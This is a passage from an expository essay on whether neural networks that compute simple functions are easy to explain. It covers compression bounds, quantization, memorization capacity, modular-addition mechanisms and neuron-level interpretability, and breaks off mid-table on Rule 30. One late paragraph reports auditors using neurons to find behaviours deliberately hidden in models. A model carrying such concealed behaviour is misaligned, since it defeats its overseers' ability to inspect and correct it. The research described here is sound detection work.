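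*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves an Occam bound with a code that is closer to an explanation. The code describes a simplified version of a model by listing the concepts that version uses from a larger pool. Listing *P* out of *m* concepts takes at most *P* log(*em*/*P*) nats, where *e* is about 2.718. For 100 out of 10,000 concepts, this is about 560 nats, or 800 bits. The bound then adds the loss caused by the simplification. But the code leaves out how the network computes the concepts.

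A network can generalize well without having a short description. Suppose a random 10% of the labels on 60,000 training images in ten classes are wrong, and a network fits all of them. Its description has to specify which labels are wrong and what they are, which takes about 47,000 bits. The Occam bound therefore can't guarantee a gap between training and test error smaller than about 0.52. But the network can still classify almost all new images correctly if the wrong labels affect its answers only for inputs very close to the mislabeled images.

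Language models mostly avoid this problem because they usually train on each text only about once and don't fit it perfectly. The main difficulty in improving their bounds is finding a shorter description of the model.

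## How far trained networks can be compressed

Engineers compress trained networks to save memory. Their results are also relevant to premise 3, because a small file encoding a network with almost the same outputs is a short description of a function close to the original.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Language models usually start with 16 bits per weight. A simple 2-bit format allows only the values −2, −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. With a scale of 0.3, the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.58 become 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.6. If 128 weights share one 16-bit scale, each weight takes up 2 + 16/128 = 2.125 bits. Better methods adjust the weights not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors, and use more bits for the layers that rounding harms most.

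Rounding a trained network's numbers to 8 bits barely affects its accuracy. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), Kurtic and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. An 8-bit format lowered accuracy by less than the measurement noise, and 4-bit weights often did as well as 8-bit ones. Some developers now release large models with many of their weights at 4 bits. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek model, all of which keep other parts of the network at higher precision.

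In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) compressed a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 to 3.74 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter. The compressed model scored 94.8 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.5 for the original. They had to train the rounded model to match the original's predictions, because rounding alone was not enough. They warn that many models labeled "2-bit" take 2.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter, because some parts stay at higher precision.

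Standard tests can also miss the damage from compression. When Sukthanker and Cameron left out steps of their method on a smaller model, its average on seven question-answering tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but its MATH-500 score fell from 43.0 to between 28.4 and 37.0. A compressed network can therefore match another on common benchmarks and still compute a noticeably different function. In that case, we can learn little about the other network's function from the compressed network's file size.

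The losses are larger below 2 bits. The 1-bit method in *HBLLM* (2025) kept 73.8% to 88.8% of the original accuracy on question answering. *pQuant* (2026) reports that in models trained at 1 bit from the start, changing any weight affects the model about equally, whereas in ordinary models some weights matter much more than others. Models trained at 1 bit may have little redundancy left to remove.

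Rounding a network to 4 bits makes its numbers coarser but keeps the same layers, connections and order of operations, so the computation is no easier to follow. At lower precision the computation itself may change. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that models fine-tuned at 3 bits or more stay close to the original, while at 2 bits or fewer their internal representations change drastically. Even a full explanation of a 2-bit model might therefore not explain the model it came from.

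### Removing weights or training a smaller network

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest ones or those whose removal should raise the loss least. Qiu and colleagues note that often only a small fraction of a network's parameters are necessary. But the file also has to record which weights remain. For example, removing half of a network's 4-bit weights leaves an average of 2 bits per original weight, but recording the positions of the remaining weights adds about 1 bit, so the file shrinks by only about a quarter. Pruning also removes steps from the computation. If enough connections are removed, the rest may be easier to trace, but a billion-parameter network that loses half its connections still has 500 million.

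Low-rank approximation replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. Replacing a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a 4,096-by-256 matrix and a 256-by-4,096 matrix reduces the number of entries from about 16.8 million to about 2.1 million, an eighth as many. The approximation works well if the original matrix mostly acts along a few hundred directions. For large language models, Qiu and colleagues rank quantization above both pruning and low-rank methods on performance per bit.

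The changes that fine-tuning makes to a trained model can be much simpler than the model itself. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that adjusting 200 numbers was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, which has 335 million parameters, to 90% of full performance on a task. They say it is unclear how this relates to the complexity of the whole model. The 200 numbers encode only what fine-tuning adds, since the model has already learned the language.

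Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A small student that imitates its teacher well shows that a function close to the teacher's has a short description. This supports premise 3 but not premise 4, because the student has its own parameters and may use a different mechanism from the teacher's.

Compressing a network's parameters directly can miss most of its simplicity. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a network with billions of parameters that starts from random weights and trains on only a few examples. The random seed, the examples and the training program describe it completely, in very few bits. But its weights are usually neither sparse nor low-rank, and one can round them only so coarsely, so a better code would describe the network's training instead.

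### The prequential code

A prequential code transmits data by encoding each item with a model trained on the items already sent. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images they both have.

1. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first few labels in a code based on the network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability *p* costs log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits.
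3. Both train their networks on these labels in exactly the same way, so the networks remain identical.
4. Alice encodes the next labels with the updated predictions, and they repeat this until Bob has every label.

Bob now has the trained network too, although Alice never sent a parameter.

With ten classes, the first labels take about 3.3 bits each to send, and later ones take fewer as the predictions improve. Suppose 50,000 labels take 0.8 bits each on average, or 40,000 bits in total, and the final network could encode the same labels at 0.3 bits each, or 15,000 bits. The message gave Bob both the labels and the network. Someone who already had the network would need only 15,000 bits for the labels, so the other 25,000 seem to describe the network. On a graph of bits per label during training, those 25,000 bits are the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

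This area is small if the data follow a very simple rule, because the loss drops quickly and then stays level. It is also small for a single pass through random data, because the loss never drops. A large area means the network kept improving for a long time.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains why this estimate isn't rigorous. The 40,000 and 15,000 bits are both upper limits, because better codes may exist, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. If a better code could send the labels to someone who already has the network in 5,000 bits, the network might account for 35,000 bits rather than 25,000.

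The result also depends on which final loss one subtracts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new examples, while other researchers subtract the loss on the training examples. The two methods give different results for a network that memorises random labels for CIFAR-10's training images. Its final training loss is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves at least the roughly 166,000 bits in the labels. Donoway and colleagues' measure gives about zero, because nothing the network learned helps with new images. Their measure suits questions about useful learning, but a full description of the network has to include the memorised labels.

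### The regret theorem

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, under certain conditions, the area is at least as large as a description length of the parameters. They call this area the regret, *R*, and measure it from the final training loss.

If we keep the images fixed, repeatedly draw their labels from the true distribution *P*, and train a network on each set of labels with the same deterministic procedure, training ends at the parameters θ with some probability *T*(θ). A code based on *T* gives θ a codeword of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*T*(θ)) bits, so parameters that training reaches more often get shorter codewords.

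If training on labels *y* gives θ, then by Bayes' rule someone who sees only θ should give *y* the probability *P*(*y*)/*T*(θ). The theorem assumes that the trained network gives its training labels at least this probability. The final network's cost for the labels is then at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*y*)) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/*T*(θ)) bits. Subtracting this cost from *L*<sub>preq</sub>, the length of Alice's whole message, gives

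*R* ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(1/*T*(θ)) + [*L*<sub>preq</sub> − log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*y*))]

The average of the part in square brackets is never negative, because no code has a shorter average length than one based on the true distribution. The average regret is therefore at least the average length of the codeword for θ.

Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network, because *T* has no known formula. The assumption requires many different labellings to lead to the same parameters, which is doubtful because changing a single label would usually alter the weights slightly. This doubt matters little if the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, because the average regret can fall short of the codeword length by at most the final network's small loss on those labels.

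A more serious limitation for explainability is that the theorem guarantees a short description of θ only in a code that nobody can write down. To decode θ, the reader would need all the training images and would have to know what training produces for every possible labelling of them.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether regret predicts the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and new examples. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, varying the depth, batch size and other settings. The correlation between regret and the gap was about 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.9 on CIFAR-100. For an existing estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data, the correlation with the gap was only 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which is impossible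 for a description length. They had learned so little that they misclassified more than three quarters of their training images.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. Each label is new to the network when Alice encodes it, so the regret per label is the average loss on unseen examples during training, minus the final training loss. The generalization gap in loss is the final network's loss on unseen examples, minus the same training loss. One would expect the two to be correlated even if neither measured the information in the parameters.

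### Coding only what the network learns

A prequential message has to include every unpredictable detail of the data, even after the network has stopped improving. Qiu and colleagues found that, for language models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the message was longer than the parameters stored at 32 bits each.

Their requential code avoids most of this overhead by describing a student model that trains on text it generates itself. At each step, Alice and Bob use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate texts from their identical students. Alice uses a teacher model trained on real data to choose one text, and sends Bob only its position in the list. Both then train their students on that text. When the student's predictions are close to the teacher's, Alice can usually choose a text near the top of the list, so its position takes few bits to send.

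At a given level of performance, larger models had shorter requential codes, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Combining the predictions of several models also shortened the code. Quantization could not have shown this, because it uses at least one bit per parameter. Finzi and colleagues do, however, give theoretical reasons to expect larger models to lose less from rounding. The code also separated structure from noise, with models learning the most bits from text, fewer from images and very few from random strings.

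This is some of the best evidence that large networks compute simpler functions than their size suggests. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the code is shorter partly because Bob does more computation. He has to repeat the whole training run, and a larger student does more work in each step. The code also describes the student, not the teacher. Bob ends up with a full set of parameters as hard to interpret as any other, and the message he used to produce them is a long list of positions.

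### Facts that have no shorter form

If a university could have been founded in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits to specify and can't be worked out from a rule. A description of a model's function has to include every such fact the model gets right, so these facts set a minimum length for the description.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit into a model by training it on biographies of invented people with random birthdays, employers and other details. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to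 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Ordinary models may lose less at 4 bits because they are not filled this close to capacity, and common benchmarks test much besides rare facts.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which can only be memorized because they have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They calculated how many bits a trained model saved in encoding the strings, and added more strings until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store the strings.

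These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the strings. They also vary between settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels on another family of transformers.

A model's capacity doesn't show how much it memorises in practice. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorisation of individual passages fell as the amount of text grew. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. This decline needn't apply to facts that recur in many documents, because storing them improves predictions throughout the data.

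Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on such facts with 1,400 questions, many of them obscure. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given performance on general benchmarks halves every three and a half months. Li concludes that skills such as reasoning compress but facts do not. The selection of questions may exaggerate the link between size and accuracy, because Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

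Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification for language models. Their skills may have short descriptions, but the functions they compute probably also contain billions of bits of facts that do not. We may still be able to explain these functions, since even a long list of facts, such as a telephone directory, can be easy to understand. Explaining them would be easier if the network stored facts separately from skills. Li's analysis divides the parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but we can't tell from the questions whether different weights are used for each.

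### The volume of good parameters

A trained network's parameters can be rounded coarsely if many nearby settings work almost as well. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same function, measures the volume of these settings. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the trained network's by at most ε. If all allowed settings have volume *W*, a code that gives larger regions shorter codewords needs log<sub>2</sub>(*W*/*V*(ε)) bits to specify this region.

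If a model has two parameters and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the area by the same factor and adds about 6.6 bits to the description. If the excess loss is just *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, the second parameter doesn't affect the loss, and the settings within ε of the minimum form a strip of width 2√ε. The same reduction in ε shrinks the strip's area only tenfold and adds about 3.3 bits.

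For small ε, the volume is in general roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A network with *d* parameters would have λ = *d*/2 if its loss rose quadratically in every direction, but neural networks have many flat directions, which make λ smaller.

Urdshals and colleagues proved that a code of this kind can send *n* data points with only about λ log *n* more bits than the best possible code, provided the network can match the true data distribution exactly. For a bowl-shaped loss the extra cost would be (*d*/2) log *n*. They also derived a less formal estimate for quantization. Rounding confines the parameters to a grid, and a cell of the grid should take up no more volume than the good region. This requires about

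(λ/*d*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε)

bits per parameter. At ε = 0.001, that is 5 bits if λ = *d*/2 and 1 bit if λ = *d*/10. The estimate is informal because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin region.

To test it, they used snapshots from the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated λ by randomly sampling parameters near each snapshot, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how much higher the loss was on average. They then rounded each snapshot's weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Snapshots with a higher estimated λ reached this limit at finer rounding. The relationship was almost perfectly linear (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.98) over the large range of snapshots included in the fit, which excluded some.

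The close fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Both quantities rose during training, and any two quantities that both rise will correlate. The theory also concerns very small increases in loss, and an increase of 0.5 is not small. Urdshals and colleagues caution that their estimates of λ depend on the settings of the estimation procedure and probably differ from the true values.

Flat directions don't necessarily make a network easier to understand either. For example, every ReLU neuron contributes one, because scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. A code can save bits by ignoring these directions, but that doesn't show what the neuron computes.

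## From a simple function to a simple mechanism

Premise 4 is that a network whose function has a short description also has a mechanism with a short description. A simple function doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism, since a network can compute the function in a roundabout way.

There is an informal reason to expect a network that learns a simple function to compute it with a simple mechanism. A mechanism that depends on only a few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it fills more of the parameter space than one that needs precise values everywhere. If training favours solutions that fill more of the space, it should favour such mechanisms. But a network can also split a job among many redundant parts, and there may be far more ways to do that than to do the job with a simple mechanism. We can only tell which effect is stronger by examining the insides of trained networks.

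### Addition on a circle

The best-studied case is modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

One line of code computes this function. A lookup table of the training answers would take about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, and would not cover other pairs. A table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits and compute the same function as the line of code. The network has roughly 227,000 parameters, so it could store either table even at one bit per parameter.

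The network first memorized the training pairs, soon getting all of them right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It represents numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. At 10 o'clock the hour hand is at 300°. Three more hours turn it another 90° to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network uses several dials, each with 113 positions and a different angle between consecutive numbers. For the dial with frequency *k*, that angle is *w*<sub>*k*</sub> = 2π*k*/113. The network adds *a* and *b* in three steps.

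1. It converts *a* into cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*) and sin(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with *b*.
2. It combines these into the coordinates of the sum, using cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*) cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*b*) − sin(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*a*) sin(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>*b*) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score Σ α<sub>*k*</sub> cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where α<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of each dial, and picks the answer with the highest score.

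If *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1. With *k* = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted 1, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's lowered the loss on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the rest slightly improved it. A few lines of trigonometry and five whole numbers therefore describe most of what this network does, which strongly supports premise 4.

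However, the network learned the lookup table first, even though the algorithm is simpler. It learned the algorithm only when the researchers used weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The simplicity bias of random parameters and plain gradient descent was therefore not enough here. With weight decay, the algorithm formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped once weight decay had removed those answers.

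### A second algorithm for the same sums

Similar networks can learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock. The other, the Pizza, also places the numbers on circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4 o'clock. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line that joins 2 and 8 through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the thin slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The method fails for 5 + 11, which also comes to 4, because these two points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

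The Pizza's score for an answer *c* on one circle is

|cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite. The second is the Clock's score. In one network, the full formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock's formula. That network got 32.8% of its answers right when it could use only one circle and 91.4% when it could use three, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

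The Clock has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, makes this easy. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can compute. Networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza when Zhong and colleagues reduced the role of attention or made the layers wider. Training seems to produce the method that is easy for the particular architecture to compute, which isn't necessarily the one a person would find simplest.

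Both methods have short descriptions, so they are compatible with premise 4. The other networks are more of a problem for it. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth number, and only the correct answer fits all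 the groups. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A more abstract description covers more networks but leaves out how each one carries out the steps.

Whether a mechanism looks simple also depends on the method of analysis. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found a mixture of all frequencies and no sign of a compact algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found one by reordering the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 3<sup>5</sup>. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, 496 of the network's 512 neurons each responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and only four frequencies stood out.

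The network turns multiplication into addition and then uses the Clock. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of runs from different random starts. The network stores the exponent of each number instead of calculating it, so the mechanism is not purely an algorithm.

### Training as a search for programs

Researchers who regard deep learning as a search for short programs think these cases illustrate a general rule. They see training as a practical counterpart to Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.

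Besides grokking, their main evidence is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In 2020, researchers who traced its weights found a car detector that combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Those detectors combine detectors for simpler shapes, and the network uses the same edge detectors to recognize many objects, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

Supporters of the hypothesis concede that such examples show only that networks can learn algorithms, and that results this clean are rare. The addition network was shallow and heavily regularised, which may have made its mechanism unusually easy to read. Supporters also have no definition of "program" that applies to neural networks. A network's parameters can change smoothly from implementing one algorithm to implementing another, with no obvious point where the first stops and the second starts. Supporters cannot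 explain how gradient descent finds good programs quickly either, when known ways of approximating Solomonoff induction take exponential time or worse.

When researchers look inside a network and find no clear order, supporters of the hypothesis reply that the tools may be at fault. Someone who studied a games console one transistor at a time would not find the game's program either, even though the console runs one. Nguyen's result is an example of apparent disorder that disappeared with the right tool. But supporters can always blame the tools, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Researchers learn more from cases where they can read the individual parts and still find no short algorithm.

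### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic in language models seems to be one of these cases. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identifies the parts of a model that matter most for simple calculations, then examines their neurons one by one. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For instance, one neuron raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it partly as a detector of results from 4 to 6.

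None of these neurons calculates the answer, but together they could still produce it. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 35. One neuron might favour results in the eighties and another might favour results that end in 2, and only 82 fits both. The study concludes that a collection of such heuristics accounts for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic, even early in training.

Addition has a very short description, yet these models perform it with a long list of special rules. This is strong evidence against premise 4 as a general law. It is not a perfect counterexample, because the models get some sums wrong, so the function they compute is not exactly addition and its shortest description may be long. The modular addition networks also trained only on addition, for thousands of passes, while a language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text.

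*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) avoids the first problem by comparing networks that produce the same output. Each network draws a single picture, such as a skull, by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. A neuron's output across all the points is itself a picture, so they could see what every neuron contributed.

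In the bred networks, the neurons divided the picture into sensible parts, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth. In the networks trained by gradient descent, the internal pictures looked disorganised, and changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated features. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such a difference can be detected only by intervening on the network's internal variables, not by testing its ordinary outputs.

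This experiment shows that gradient descent can find a messy mechanism when a neat one exists, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens in large models. A network that draws only one picture gains nothing from making the mouth adjustable, but one that has to draw thousands of faces might. Picbreeder's visitors may also have unknowingly favoured networks with orderly parts, because such networks produce more interesting variations.

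### Looking for the shortest mechanism

If a network contains simple mechanisms that researchers have overlooked, a direct search for short descriptions might find them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method that splits a network's parameters into components. It defines the network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the total description length of its behaviour per data point. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) states the goal as three conditions:

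- The components add up to the network's original parameters.
- The network uses as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, meaning that it involves few weight matrices and has a low rank in each.

The original method runs the network on an input, estimates which components mattered most, and runs it again with only those. It then adjusts the components until the second run gives the same output as the first. The later method instead randomly removes components it rates as unimportant for that input and checks that the output stays the same.

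A short description per data point doesn't guarantee a short description of the whole network. If a network stores 10,000 unrelated facts in 10,000 components and uses one at a time, its computation on any single input has a short description, but a description of the whole network has to list all 10,000. A successful decomposition could therefore make a network much easier to understand without showing that its mechanism is short. Researchers have not yet found a decomposition that works for ordinary language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) still treats a readable way of splitting up their parameters as yet to be discovered.

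OpenAI researchers have tried to make the mechanism simple during training instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, and called what remained a circuit.

One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to distinguish single from double. An attention step then copies the opening mark's type to the end of the string.

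On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models.

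If a model can reach the same loss with circuits a sixteenth of the size, ordinary training apparently doesn't find the simplest mechanism available. But the researchers measured circuits by the connections between a model's own units, and a mechanism that looks large by that measure may be compact by another, as the multiplication network was. Even if each task has a small circuit, the whole model may not have a short description. The circuits are also approximations, and more accurate ones need more connections.

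### Reading individual neurons

Ordinary language models may be easier to interpret than all this suggests. Many researchers stopped studying single neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

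In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this pessimism was a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs are extensions of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

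Cammarata warns that the figures are rough and depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. But others have reached similar conclusions by different methods:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with the concepts found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into readable pieces. Neurons did just as well at describing the model's behaviour with few parts.
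- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Qwen language model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. From a short description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

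Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems confusing if one looks only at when it activates, because the two topics are unrelated, but its contribution is simple because it adds the same name in both cases.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts. The facts are therefore still readable, which is more encouraging for explainability than the fractured networks that produced images of skulls, although several readable neurons could still compute the same thing.

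The tests are less demanding than they might sound. The 95% accuracy is for telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is easier than telling them from similar passages that don't. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

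### Readable parts and a short whole

A network made of readable neurons could still have a very long description. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% of the neurons in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

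These figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing each neuron in ten words would take 13 million words, and describing only those the model needs for a single token would take nearly 3 million. These descriptions would still not explain how the neurons work together.

The count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. Cammarata found that when an image network has more neurons, a general car detector splits into detectors for many kinds of car. Someone who understands one of these detectors largely understands the others, so a good description could cover the whole group. Researchers may also find larger patterns that organise thousands of neurons, as five frequencies organise the addition network. But nobody has yet found such patterns for most of a language model, and the arithmetic heuristics suggest that some of its abilities may not have them.

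For language models, the evidence therefore favours weakening premise 4 to the claim that the mechanism has a great many parts, most of them simple. This may be enough for many practical purposes. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, individual neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. The auditor had to find the few neurons involved but did not need to explain the rest.

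Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain whole networks, which was its main goal for years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. Lindsey attributes the change mostly to how urgent these problems have become, not to any discovery that a full explanation is impossible.

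## Short programs whose behaviour has no shortcut

Premise 5 is that people can explain a short mechanism. Some programs are short enough to learn in a minute, yet nobody knows how to predict what they will do without running them.

### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, step after step, by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. These are the eight bits of Rule 30:

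| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. Suppose the automaton starts with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 is in the middle of 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself is in the middle of 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right is in the middle of 100 and becomes 1. Repeating this gives:

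| Step | Cells, from the first 1 to the last | Middle cell |
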